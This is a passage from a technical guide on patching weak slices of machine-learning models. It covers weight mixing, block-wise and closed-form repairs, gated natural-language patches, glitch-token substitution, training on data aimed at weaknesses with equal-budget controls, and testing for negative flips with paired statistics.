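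Stopping the fine-tuning early, lowering the learning rate or penalising movement away from the old weights gave much the same trade-offs between the two tasks. But each new trade-off with those methods needs another training run, whereas a developer can change α after training. The patched model is also the same size as the original and needs no more compute to run.

The search for α should weight the two accuracies to reflect real use, because maximising their plain average can favour a model that answers fewer queries correctly overall. Suppose that, in the earlier set of 10,000 queries, fine-tuning raises accuracy on complex queries from 50% to 80% but lowers it on simple ones from 90% to 85%, while mixing with α = 0.5 gives 72% and 90%. The fine-tuned model has the higher plain average, at 82.5% against 81%. But it answers 150 more complex queries correctly and 475 fewer simple ones,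 while the mixture answers 110 more complex queries correctly and just as many simple ones as before.

PAINT worked better on larger models. Ilharco and colleagues compared each patched model with the best mixture for each task separately, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They suggest that a large network needs smaller weight changes to fit new data, and the weights of the larger models were more similar before and after fine-tuning. Vision transformers, the type of network in most of their experiments, were also easier to patch than older ResNets of similar size.

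A small α doesn't confine the patch's effects to the weak task. When the researchers patched CLIP on half of the classes in a satellite-image dataset, accuracy on the other half rose by 7.3 points. When they trained CLIP on images with the wrong class name digitally added, accuracy on real photographs of objects with misleading notes stuck to them rose by 41 points. But one patch for satellite images lowered accuracy on another satellite dataset by 1.3 points.

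### Several patches in one model

PAINT can combine patches for several tasks in three ways. Joint patching merges all the training data, fine-tunes once and mixes the result with the original model once. Sequential patching handles one task at a time, starting each round from the last patched model. Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy for each task and then mixes the copies with the original.

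Ilharco and colleagues compared these methods on the nine weak tasks, scoring each by the average of its ImageNet accuracy and its mean accuracy on the nine tasks. Joint patching did best. On the largest model, it scored 15.8 points above the unpatched model and only half a point below a set of specialised models, one per task. Parallel patching beat the unpatched model but did worst of the methods, perhaps because no copy of the model trains on all the tasks.

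Sequential patching came close to joint patching on large models. On a small model, fine-tuning on the tasks one after another without mixing lowered combined accuracy by 4.6 points, while mixing after each task raised it by 11 points. Some forgetting still built up over the rounds. A team that expects to patch a model repeatedly should keep the training data from each patch so that it can later patch everything jointly.

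### Mixing in language models

PAINT's results come from image classifiers from 2022, and the evidence for language models is weaker. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) includes a test of WiSE-FT, the earlier mixing method that PAINT extends, on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The general score is the average over two sets of exam questions, a mathematics test and a programming test.

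| Llama 3 8B | RTE | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | 89.0% | 14.0% |
| Mixed (WiSE-FT) | 88.9% | 43.3% |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | 86.6% | 62.0% |
| The paper's pruning method | 89.7% | 62.4% |

Mixing kept almost the whole gain on RTE but recovered only about 60% of the lost general ability. On Qwen2 7B it recovered more, reaching about 69% against the original's 76%. Fine-tuning had done unusual damage here, leaving both models near chance on the exam questions and at zero on programming. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, avoided nearly all of that damage and scored only two or three points below each model's best result on RTE.

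A smaller α might have preserved more. *MergeBench* (2025), which compares ways of merging specialised language models, found less forgetting with smaller mixing coefficients and with updates that change few weights.

Mixing can also fail. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) mixed the weights of three 7-billion-parameter models with those of the versions they had been trained from. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, adding even a little of the earlier weights made the trained model worse, severely so for OpenThinker3. The original OpenThinker improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The researchers suspect that long training had moved the weights too far for a straight-line mixture to work.

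The choice of supported task also matters. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) compares mixing, added general data and penalties on weight changes, and reports that these general methods do not preserve a model's ability to follow instructions specific to translation. A model could keep its general knowledge but stop following requests for a formal tone. The search for α can't protect this ability unless the held-out data includes such requests.

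Mixing is still worth trying after a short fine-tuning run, since it takes only a few evaluations. For a language model, LoRA is a sensible alternative to test alongside it.

### Training one block at a time

Another way to make a smaller change is to alter only the weights most involved in the failure. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, tried this on toxic text from three small models of the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. They had pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompts. At each training step, their method measures how strongly the model's loss on some toxic examples depends on the weights in each block, a group of layers. It picks the block with the largest gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with the weights) and updates only that block, using

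L = a · loss on the harmless continuations + KL(patched ‖ original) on ordinary text

The KL term discourages changes on ordinary text, using the same measure of difference as CAMEL. The figures are averages over the three models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Toxicity (0–100) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.6 | 17.1 |
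| All weights, with the KL term | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| All weights, trained on preferences (DPO) | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Most sensitive block at each step | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| One block chosen in advance | 28.0 | 18.9 |
| Least sensitive block at each step | 43.4 | 19.3 |

Choosing the right block clearly mattered, and so did choosing again at each step. In the largest model, one block was far more sensitive than the others, and repairing only that block worked as well as choosing again at each step. In the other two models, sensitivity was spread more evenly across the blocks, and repairing a single block chosen in advance did almost nothing.

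The repair still raised perplexity by 11%. Because the chosen block can change at every step, the finished patch may also have altered much of the network. Imtiaz and colleagues tested repairs only for toxicity, on models with at most 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity also can't show which correct answers a patch broke.

### Solving for the patch directly

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, repair code models that use outdated library functions. For example, a model may keep passing a parameter called "loop" to a Python function that no longer accepts it. Their method, ASTRA, computes the weight changes by solving equations instead of training. It needs a description of the new interface and one correct solution:

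1. Run the model on the correct solution, and compare the score of each correct token with that of its strongest competitor. A token counts as failing if its lead is below five points.
2. Find the neurons that contribute most to these score differences. Each neuron adds its own vector to the model's internal state, and the patch will change that vector.
3. Solve for the changes that raise every failing token's lead to five points.
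4. Measure again, because later layers react to the change, and repeat for up to ten rounds.

The third step solves Aλ = γ, where γ lists how far each token falls short, λ lists the strength of each correction, and A records how each correction affects every token. Suppose two tokens are each 2 points short, and correcting either one lowers the other's lead by half as much. Correcting the first by 2 leaves the second 3 short, and correcting the second by 3 then leaves the first 1.5 short again. Solving both equations together gives a correction of 4 for each, so each token gains 4 from its own correction and loses 2 from the other's, which closes the 2-point gap. When Gu and colleagues corrected tokens one at a time, the share of tasks solved fell by 34 points.

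Across three models and two benchmarks of changed Python and Rust functions, the repaired models solved 66.7% of the tasks, compared with 20.1% before repair and 48.4% with STAR, the best earlier method on average. A repair took 2.7 seconds. However, each test task was the same one used for the repair, reworded and without the interface description, so the results don't show whether the model would use the changed function correctly in another program.

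To measure side effects, the researchers repaired one programming problem at a time and checked 32 others. Overlap with the reference solutions fell by 0.1% and 2.0% on the two larger models, and by 4.1% on a model with one billion parameters, where the patch changes a larger share of the neurons. AlphaEdit, an existing editing method, caused losses of 1.4%, 4.8% and 10.8%. These tests compared predicted tokens with the reference without running any code, so they could miss a small change that breaks a program.

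Another option is to copy back some layers from an older version of the model that did the task better. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) raised one model's score on mathematics problems from 16% to 26% this way in *Beyond Learning*. But they used only 50 questions, tried copying different numbers of layers, and reported the best score on those same questions, so luck may explain part of the gain.

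### Patches written as rules

All the patches so far change the model's weights for every input. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, instead let a developer write a rule, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". A gate estimates the probability g that the condition c holds for an input x. A second part, the interpreter I, makes a new prediction from the input and the consequence q. With f as the original model, the result is

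g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

Suppose a rule labels one-star reviews as negative, and the original model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive. If the gate assigns an 80% probability that the rule applies, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 90% = 18%, and the prediction flips to negative. For a review that deducts one star but praises everything else, the gate should assign a low probability. If it assigns 10%, the combined chance is 81% and the prediction stays positive. A simple text search for "1 star" would wrongly apply the rule to this review.

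The researchers trained both parts once, on artificial sentences, and could then add rules without further training. The sentences contained invented words such as "wug" whose meanings changed from one example to the next, so the interpreter had to read the rule to find out what each word meant.

In simple artificial tests of restaurant reviews, the patches gave the right answer every time they applied and never changed a prediction when they didn't. The gains on real text were smaller:

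| Test | Original model | With patches | Number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention stars, accuracy | 93.1% | 94.5% | 2 |
| Reviews with slang, accuracy | 89.1% | 93.2% | One or more per slang term |
| Is this couple married? (F1) | 65.5 | 72.9 | 7 |

Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the star reviews and the marriage task. Sixteen were enough for the slang, but further fine-tuning made the model misread the slang words when they were used in their ordinary sense, as in "The bomb was found by the police at the restaurant".

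The experiments used T5-large, a model from 2019 that was poor at following written instructions. Putting the rule directly into its input changed 36% of predictions in one test where the rule didn't apply. Current language models follow instructions far better, so a developer would now try a written instruction first. The instruction still needs testing on inputs where the rule shouldn't apply, especially those that share words with the rule.

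### When a gate fires wrongly

The marriage task shows how unreliable a learned gate can be. Six of the seven rules, when used alone, lowered the score below the original model's. The gate gave high values too readily, so a rule about daughters could change the answer for people who had none. With all seven rules available, the system applied only the one with the highest gate value, which was more often suitable. But when Murty and colleagues checked the changed predictions, the chosen rule's condition was true in only 43% of cases. Among changes that led to the right answer, it was true in 72%.

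These rules therefore interact. Deleting one may make a worse one apply instead, so a developer has to test the whole collection after every addition or removal.

Wrong firing does more harm when the slice is rare. Suppose a gate fires on 90% of the 500 complex queries in the earlier example and wrongly fires on 5% of the 9,500 simple ones. It applies the patch to 450 complex queries and 475 simple ones, so more than half of the patched queries are simple. If the patch raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on complex queries and lowers it by 10 on simple ones, it gains 90 correct answers and loses about 48. Without a gate, it would gain 100 and lose 950. If the gate fired on 10% of the simple queries instead of 5%, the patch would lose 95 correct answers, slightly more than the 90 it gains.

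### GlitchPatch: a gate that can't misjudge

A gate can simply check a list if the developer can identify the faulty inputs exactly. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for glitch tokens, which are entries in a language model's vocabulary that the model handles wrongly. One model answered a question about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as if it were a game about building forts. The researchers counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. On average, 14.9% of the vocabulary was faulty by this definition.

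The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Tang and colleagues first tried to force a different split by deleting the rules that join smaller pieces into glitch tokens. This repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens in two models, but it broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones. For example, deleting the rule that forms "rastructure" also stopped "Infrastructure" from forming. The total number of faulty tokens rose in both models.

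GlitchPatch leaves these rules alone and replaces a glitch token only where it appears in an input. For each glitch token, it searches beforehand for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text and performs well in a set of short tests. It saves the sequence in a table only if the sequence also passes separate confirmation tests. When a request arrives, the system looks up each token in the table and replaces any that match.

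Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired a mean of 85.10% of the glitch tokens and reduced their share of the vocabulary to 2.3%. GlitchCleaner, the best of the earlier methods, repaired 70.7%. It adds a small trained component inside the model, with a gate meant to activate it only for glitch tokens, yet it broke 713 normal tokens over the ten models, while GlitchPatch broke none. If an input contains no token on GlitchPatch's list, the model receives exactly the same numbers as before, so it gives the same probabilities for every answer.

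That guarantee doesn't cover inputs that contain a listed token. Replacing the token could change the answer to another part of the same question, although accuracy on questions about neighbouring words moved by at most 0.2 points. Repairing a token also doesn't ensure a correct answer. In practical tests, such as copying a string or completing a name in code, accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

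The substitution added less than 0.1% to the average response time. Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors, and the developer has to rebuild it whenever the model's weights change, including after another patch.

### Choosing how to confine a patch

| Approach | Data needed | Extra cost at run time | Which other inputs it can affect | Many patches |
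|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weights | Training data for the weak task, held-out data for weak and supported tasks | None | All | Forgetting builds up, though less than without mixing |
| Training the most sensitive block | Pairs of bad and good answers, ordinary text | None | All | Untested |
| Solving for the patch | One description and one solution per fault, plus some reference prompts | None | All | Untested |
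| Written rules with a learned gate | Artificial training examples once, then one sentence per rule | One gate check per rule | Those on which the gate fires wrongly | Rules compete, and only one applies |
| Exact replacement of tokens | A list of faulty tokens and automatic tests | Under 0.1% on average | Only those containing a listed token | One table holds them all |

Gu and colleagues started every repair from the original weights, so the small side effects they measured are those of a single patch. They did not test patching the same model repeatedly, as a team might do over years, and they cite earlier work in which many successive edits damaged a model's general abilities. A team that uses this method should measure the side effects again after every few patches, always against the original model, because small losses that each look acceptable may add up.

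Errors also add up across gates. If 20 gates each fire wrongly on 1% of ordinary inputs, independently of one another, about 18% of those inputs will trigger at least one patch. Murty and colleagues apply only the best-matching patch. This prevents several patches from altering one answer, but it also means their system can't combine "caviar is a kind of food" with a patch about food. Checking every patch also takes longer as the collection grows, though they suggest a quick search to find the few worth checking.

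An exact gate is the safest choice when a program can recognise the target slice exactly from the input. This might work for questions that name a particular renamed column, but it won't work for questions that need three tables, because the tables can only be counted from the correct query. A learned gate then has to estimate the number, whether it applies a patch or sends the question to another model. If that estimate is poor, a small change to the weights is easier to test, since there is only one new model to compare with the old one.

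## Training a language model on data aimed at its weaknesses

When no gate can reliably recognise a weak slice, the developer can instead train the model further on examples of what it does badly. This suits a slice that is weak because the model saw too few such examples or lacks a skill. The work has four steps:

1. Describe the weakness, either in words ("questions that join three tables and compare two years") or as a pattern that a program can search for.
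2. Have another language model generate examples that fit the description, or retrieve matching text from an existing collection.
3. Train the model on this data.
4. Train a second copy on an equal amount of data chosen without regard to the weakness, and compare the two on held-out questions.

### The equal-budget control

The fourth step is easy to skip, but without it the developer can't tell whether aiming the data at the model's weaknesses helped, because almost any extra training can raise a score. The new examples may show the model what form the answer should take, and solutions written by a stronger model may improve its reasoning in general.

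Suppose a model answers 50% of complex database questions correctly, and training it on 1,000 generated complex questions raises that to 62%. If training the original model on 1,000 generated database questions of all kinds instead raises it to 59%, then targeting complex questions added only 3 of the 12 points.

The targeted and control training sets should come from the same generator and use the same format. They should match in number of tokens as well as examples, because solutions to hard questions tend to be longer. The comparison should also include the original model, because untargeted training can do harm, and a targeted model may beat its control and still be worse than the original.

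### New questions for EvalTree's weak groups

Zeng and colleagues ran such a comparison with EvalTree, their method for sorting a benchmark into a tree of skills and finding the ones a model is weak at. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on DS-1000, a benchmark of short data-science programs in Python. With a threshold of 40%, they found nine weak groups on MATH and five on DS-1000.

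To make a training example, they picked one weak group at random and gave GPT-4o mini the group's description and five of its benchmark questions. GPT-4o mini wrote a new question that tested the same skill, then a solution. They made only 128 examples this way. For the control, GPT-4o mini also wrote 128 examples, but from a description of the whole benchmark ("General mathematical reasoning capability", followed by a list of topics) and five sample questions that could come from any group.

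| | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| Trained on data for EvalTree's weak groups | 52.4% | 36.9% |

On MATH, training on data aimed at the weaknesses that EvalTree reported raised accuracy by 3.7 points, 2.5 times the gain of about 1.5 points from generic data. On the 1,000 test questions, that is 37 more correct answers compared with about 15. The trained models' scores are averages over five random seeds, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. Data aimed at the weaknesses that TextDiff and QualEval reported helped less, although all three methods supplied the same number of weaknesses.

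These scores cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether the weak groups improved more than the others. Some of the training solutions were probably wrong, because GPT-4o mini wrote each one in a single attempt and has weak groups of its own on MATH, such as trigonometry. A developer who can check generated answers with a program, for instance by running each database query, should do so before training.

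How the questions are grouped can also matter. When Zeng and colleagues built the tree with a different clustering algorithm, the result on MATH was about the same, but the gain on DS-1000 fell from 7.7 points to 4.2.

### Sampling weak combinations of operations

Li and colleagues at Baidu selected examples from a pool of synthetic instruction data to train their model. To decide which to choose, they labelled 9,304 questions from three mathematics benchmarks with the operations each requires. The model correctly answered 74.5% of the questions that required only arithmetic, but only 27.5% of those that also required identifying the relevant concept, writing equations, manipulating symbols and chaining several steps.

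They also measured whether operations are harder together than their separate effects suggest. For a main operation u and two others, a and b, the composition effect is

C = r(u, a, b) − [r(u, a) + r(u, b)]

where r is the percentage change in accuracy relative to all questions that involve u. Accuracy on arithmetic questions was 49.1%. It was 40.5% if they also needed several steps (a fall of 18%), 37.9% if they needed symbolic manipulation (23%), and 25.4% if they needed both (48%). The two separate falls add up to about 40%, so C is −8. For counting combined with equations and comparisons, C was −42.7. This locates the errors without fully explaining them, since questions that need more operations may also be longer or harder in other ways.

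Li and colleagues then ranked the combinations by weakness, matched examples from the pool to the worst ones, and drew a random sample weighted towards them, with a limit on repeats. They tested the trained model on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and reported Pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

| | Pass@128 before | Pass@128 after |
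|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.67% (2 of 30) | 26.67% (8 of 30) |
| AIME 2026 | 0.00% (0 of 30) | 26.67% (8 of 30) |

Pass@128 is a generous measure because it counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸. When p is 1%, that chance is 72%, but a user who asks once will get a wrong answer 99% of the time.

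The rise is unlikely to be luck. Before the training, the model's single-attempt accuracy was 0.05% on AIME 2025 and zero on AIME 2026, or about two correct answers in 7,680 attempts. Another run of the model as it was before the training should solve about two problems, not 16.

It is less clear how much of the rise came from choosing the examples. The "before" scores come from a model that had not yet trained on any of the added instruction data, so the rise also includes the effect of training on such data, however it was chosen. Li and colleagues held the training recipe and the amount of instruction data fixed. Comparing the model's score with that of a model trained on an equally large sample drawn without the weights isolates the effect of selection.

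### What reinforcement learning can't repair on its own

A developer might hope to avoid collecting data by using reinforcement learning. In the version common for mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A widely used algorithm called GRPO scores each answer by

(reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

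where the group is the set of answers to one question and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

When a model samples eight answers per question, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 83% of the time if the model's success rate on the question is 20%. This falls to 8% at a success rate of 1%, and to about 0.4% at the Baidu model's starting rate on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning alone can do little for a slice with such a low success rate, because the model has almost no correct answers to learn from. Researchers disagree about how much a curriculum that starts with easier questions, or longer training, can extend this limit.

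Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, found that failures can persist even on questions the model sometimes solves. They trained OLMo2-1B, a small model with public training data, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 47%. They looked for short phrases common in wrong answers, such as "there's a mistake". Late in training, answers containing one of these phrases were right 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest.

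The share of answers containing such a phrase stayed between 5% and 7% throughout training, and their success rate rose only as fast as overall accuracy. Yet for 46% of the affected questions, at least one of the model's other answers was correct. The model could often solve these questions, but reinforcement learning had not taught it to avoid the unproductive path or to recover from it.

### Retrieving text that contains the failing phrases

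To choose more training text, Wang and Chen searched OLMo2's public training data for exact matches to the phrases and took a passage of about 2,000 tokens around each match. This gave 35 million tokens, divided equally among the phrases. They trained the original model to predict the next token in these passages, then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings.

The control went through the same process with neutral search terms such as "step 1". In some runs, Wang and Chen added the text before mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected, reasoning-rich material. In others, they trained the released model on it. The mixed task in the table averages GSM8K with three tests of knowledge and common sense.

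| Task and model | No added text | Neutral text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OLMo2-1B before mid-training | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Mixed, OLMo2-1B before mid-training | 43.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% |
| GSM8K, OLMo2-1B as released | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Mixed, OLMo2-1B as released | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 74.5% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Mixed, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
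| Mixed, Qwen3-4B | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

The targeted text beat the neutral text in 10 of the 11 GSM8K and mixed-task settings, although one of those wins needed 100 million tokens. If targeting made no difference and the settings were independent, 10 or more wins would occur 0.6% of the time. But several settings share a model or a set of retrieved text, so the evidence is weaker than that.

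The individual gains are small compared with the variation between runs. When Wang and Chen repeated the GSM8K experiments on OLMo2-1B with three random seeds, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.5 points. Before mid-training, the three targeted runs scored 39.2%, 38.9% and 36.5%, and the three controls scored 35.6%, 35.8% and 37.1%. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives p ≈ 0.13 for the two-point difference in means. Wang and Chen treat differences below about one point as no effect, and two of the six gains over neutral text in the table are that small.

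The neutral text also made the model worse in four of the seven rows, so part of the targeted text's lead comes from avoiding that harm. On the mixed task with the released OLMo2-1B, targeted text scored 2.0 points higher than neutral text but 1.1 points lower than no added text. A team that compared targeted text only with neutral text, the equal-budget control, would have missed this drop and released a worse model.

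In one test, an ordinary curated collection of mathematics text worked as well as the retrieved text. With the released OLMo2-1B, 35 million tokens from the collection gave 60.7% on GSM8K, compared with 60.6% for the retrieved text. If such a collection already exists for the weak subject, trying it first takes less work than mining phrases.

Training on more text didn't help either. Before any reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-4B on 35 million targeted tokens raised its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 37.5% to 40.5%. Training it on a billion tokens lowered the average to 18.8%, and replacing half of those tokens with random documents didn't prevent the drop.

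### Missing skills and bad habits

The small gains on OLMo2-1B don't seem to come from repairing the failures that Wang and Chen targeted. After the extra training, the model wrote "Let's recheck" in 2,166 answers, up from 591, but only 6.3% of those answers were right, compared with 5.6% before.

The training had a much larger effect on phrases that name a definite operation. Before the training, none of Qwen3-4B's 56 answers containing "the inverse of A" were correct. Afterward, 2,219 answers contained the phrase, and half of them were correct. Wang and Chen suggest that a model can learn from text how to invert a matrix, but that rechecking helps only if the model can identify its mistake on the particular question.

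This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak. The later group has 40 times as many answers containing the phrase, so it probably includes easier questions. Across all the phrases behind one set of text retrieved for Qwen3-4B's own failures, Wang and Chen found that the success rate fell from 41% to 37%. A developer should therefore test the model on the same held-out questions before and after training, rather than rely on how often answers containing a phrase succeed.

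### Adding rare grammar to the training text

Training two models from scratch and changing only the data is a cleaner test of whether missing data causes a weakness. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They evaluated the models on BLiMP, 67 grammar tests made of sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing gives 50%. After training on 100 million tokens of web text, GPT-2 scored below 50% on nine of the tests.

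For each of the nine, they trained a new model with 1% of the web text replaced by synthetic documents. A larger language model wrote the documents in many genres, from legal notices to children's stories, and each had to include a sentence with the target construction. The million synthetic tokens contained only about 3,000 such sentences. For one control model, the 1% was random synthetic text.

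The eight models trained for the other constructions can serve as further controls, since each received the same amount of synthetic text. The fourth column in this table shows their average score.

| Grammatical sentence in the pair | Web text only | Random synthetic text | Text for other constructions | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only guests who Ann invited have ever complained" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 34.2% | 69.4% |
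| "Has Tom ever complained?" | 30.8% | 25.2% | 28.8% | 44.2% |
| "It's himself who the boy blamed" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 40.5% | 78.9% |
| "Tom will buy which coat?" | 45.3% | 44.6% | 43.2% | 63.2% |
| "The girls who met Tom hurt themselves" | 49.0% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 46.0% |

Training on targeted text raised the score on eight of the nine tests. On each of those eight, the targeted model also beat all eight models trained for other constructions, which is much stronger evidence than beating a single control. Two of the eight scores were still below 50%, including the one for "Has Tom ever complained?".

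The other controls also show how misleading a single comparison can be. On the first test in the table, the targeted model scored 48.5 points higher than the model trained on web text alone, but training on text written for other constructions also raised the score, by 13 points on average and by as much as 24.5.

Scores did not improve on the ninth test, which uses sentences like the one about the girls and Tom. They stayed below 50% with 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% targeted text. In that sentence, "themselves" has to agree with "girls", although "Tom" is closer. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that this distance makes the rule harder to learn, and that learning it may take many more examples.

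Very little data was enough to improve the model's performance on some constructions. About 30 examples of the "It's himself" type raised its score on that construction from 37.2% to 72.3%. Training on general text had not taught models this construction well. GPT-2 scored 36.2% on the same test after training on 10 billion tokens of web text, and Llama 3 70B scored 49.6% after more than 15 trillion tokens.

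These models learned from the targeted text during their original training, so the experiment shows that missing data caused the failures, but not that a short round of fine-tuning would repair a finished model. It supports collecting examples when a construction is rare and has a clear rule. If a slice doesn't improve as the developer adds examples, the developer should look for another cause.

### When the data teaches the test's format

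Generated examples often copy the test's format, so a model can raise its score by learning the format alone. This risk is high for a model with little training in following instructions. Before reinforcement learning, for example, OLMo2-1B rarely wrote its final answer in the format the GSM8K scorer required. Its initial score of 0.2% is therefore a poor measure of its arithmetic, and part of the rise to 47% must come from learning to present an answer. The stopping fault that Li and colleagues found on BBH also distorted scores, but by lowering them.

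Taken alone, the rise from 29.2% to 36.9% in Zeng and colleagues' DS-1000 experiment has the same weakness. They used a base model without instruction training, and they prompted GPT-4o mini to use the sample problems to understand "the desired problem format". The generic data had the same format, so its score shows how much that format could contribute. This is another reason to build the control with the same generator and prompt.

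Such a control fails when the format itself belongs to the target slice. Renduchintala and Bhatia specified each construction with a template that closely follows the grammatical sentences in the test, so a model could learn to prefer a word order without learning the rule behind it. Training on the first construction in the table raised the score on a related test of "only" and "ever" from 55.1% to 98.4%. This rise is poor evidence that the model learned the rule, because text written for six of the eight other constructions also raised the score to 87% or more.

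A developer can check whether a model has learned a skill or only the form of the answers by varying the two independently in tests. For a model trained on questions that join three tables, one test would keep the joins but change the form, for instance by asking the model to choose the correct query from four similar ones. Another would keep the form but ask about a single table. If the model improves as much on the single-table questions as on the three-table ones, but not at all on the multiple-choice questions, it has probably learned how to write its answers and still can't do the joins.

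## Testing what a patch broke

A patch that teaches a model to join three tables may also make it worse at looking up an address. Suppose a patch raises accuracy on the complex queries in the earlier set of 10,000 from 50% to 70%, which adds 100 correct answers. It also lowers accuracy on the simple ones from 90% to 89%, which loses 95. Average accuracy moves from 88.00% to 88.05%, so anyone who looks only at the average will think the patch did nothing.

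Slice accuracy reveals both changes but still hides what happened to individual queries. To see that, the developer runs both models on the same queries and counts four outcomes:

| Queries | Both right | Repairs (only the new model is right) | Negative flips (only the old model is right) | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8,305 | 150 | 245 | 800 |
| Complex | 230 | 120 | 20 | 130 |

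The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that became wrong. Here it is 2.9% (245/8,550) on simple queries and 8% (20/250) on complex ones. The rate is higher on complex queries, the slice that the patch improved, so some people who ask them will find that a query that used to work now fails.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this definition. Other papers divide by the whole test set. The figures in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) fit that second definition, and the paper's 9.15% for an updated image classifier would be 12.3% under the first. Two rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

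### Paired tests and the size of the regression set

To test whether the loss on simple queries could be luck, the developer can use McNemar's test, which counts only the queries that exactly one model got right. If the patch made no difference overall, repairs and negative flips would be equally likely. The test statistic is

z = (245 − 150) / √(245 + 150) = 4.8

Luck alone would produce a z this far from zero about twice in a million tests. If the developer had tested each model on its own set of 9,500 simple queries, the same accuracies would give a z of only about 2.2. The paired test is more sensitive because both models are tested on the same easy and hard queries.

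Pairing also saves work. If both models return the same answer, the query can't be a repair or a flip, so people need to judge only the queries where the answers differ.

The regression set is held-out data from outside the target slice, used to check what a patch broke. Suppose it contains 500 simple queries chosen at random. On average, 13 will be negative flips and 8 will be repairs, which gives a z of about 1.1. A test on a set of this size would detect the net loss at the usual 5% level only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 3,300 queries.

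The absence of a significant loss is a weak reason to release a patch, because a test on a small enough regression set will almost never detect one. With 13 flips and 8 repairs in 500 queries, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 2.8.

Random sampling works especially badly when the damage falls on one kind of query. Suppose 500 of the simple queries ask about dates, and they account for 120 of the negative flips but only 10 of the repairs. Accuracy has fallen by 22 points on date queries and risen slightly on the other simple queries. A random regression set of 500 would contain only about 26 date queries. A set of 100 date queries would contain about 24 flips and 2 repairs, which gives a z of 4.3. The regression set should therefore include extra examples from slices that resemble the target and from slices where errors do the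 most harm.

If none of n previously correct answers on a critical slice became wrong after the patch, the actual negative flip rate for that slice is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, the developer needs 300 such answers with no flips.

### Why a repair spreads

Most patches change weights that the model also uses for other inputs. Weight mixing and gates reduce the resulting damage but don't always prevent it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how learning new facts can disturb old ones. In their simplified model, the internal representation of every fact's subject has a part in common with all the others, and α measures how large that part is. While the model trains on new facts, its internal state h for an old fact changes at approximately the rate

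dh/dt = −α · δ

where δ is the average error gradient over the new facts. Nothing in this formula is specific to the old fact, so all the old facts move in the same direction. If the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, the shift favours that part, and the model stops giving correct answers that lie elsewhere.

Palit and colleagues saw this in a transformer they trained on invented biographies. Its recall of one set of old facts collapsed early in fine-tuning, partly returned as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. When the new answers were spread more widely, recall declined slowly from the start. A regression test can therefore give very different results depending on when training stops. The finding also suggests a risk for targeted data, since training only on three-table queries may push a model towards joins on questions that need one table.

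Stopping a classifier from using one spurious feature can make it rely more on another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In the pictures in UrbanCars, one of their datasets, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. A repair that stops the classifier from using the background can make it rely more on the object.

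Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when this happens in a simplified linear classifier. Each feature has a strength. The margin for a group of images is the strength of the true evidence, plus the strengths of the spurious features that point to the right answer, minus the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. The classifier gets the group right if the margin is above zero, and a complete patch for a spurious feature removes its term. Suppose the strengths are 1 for the car, 3 for the background and 1.5 for the object:

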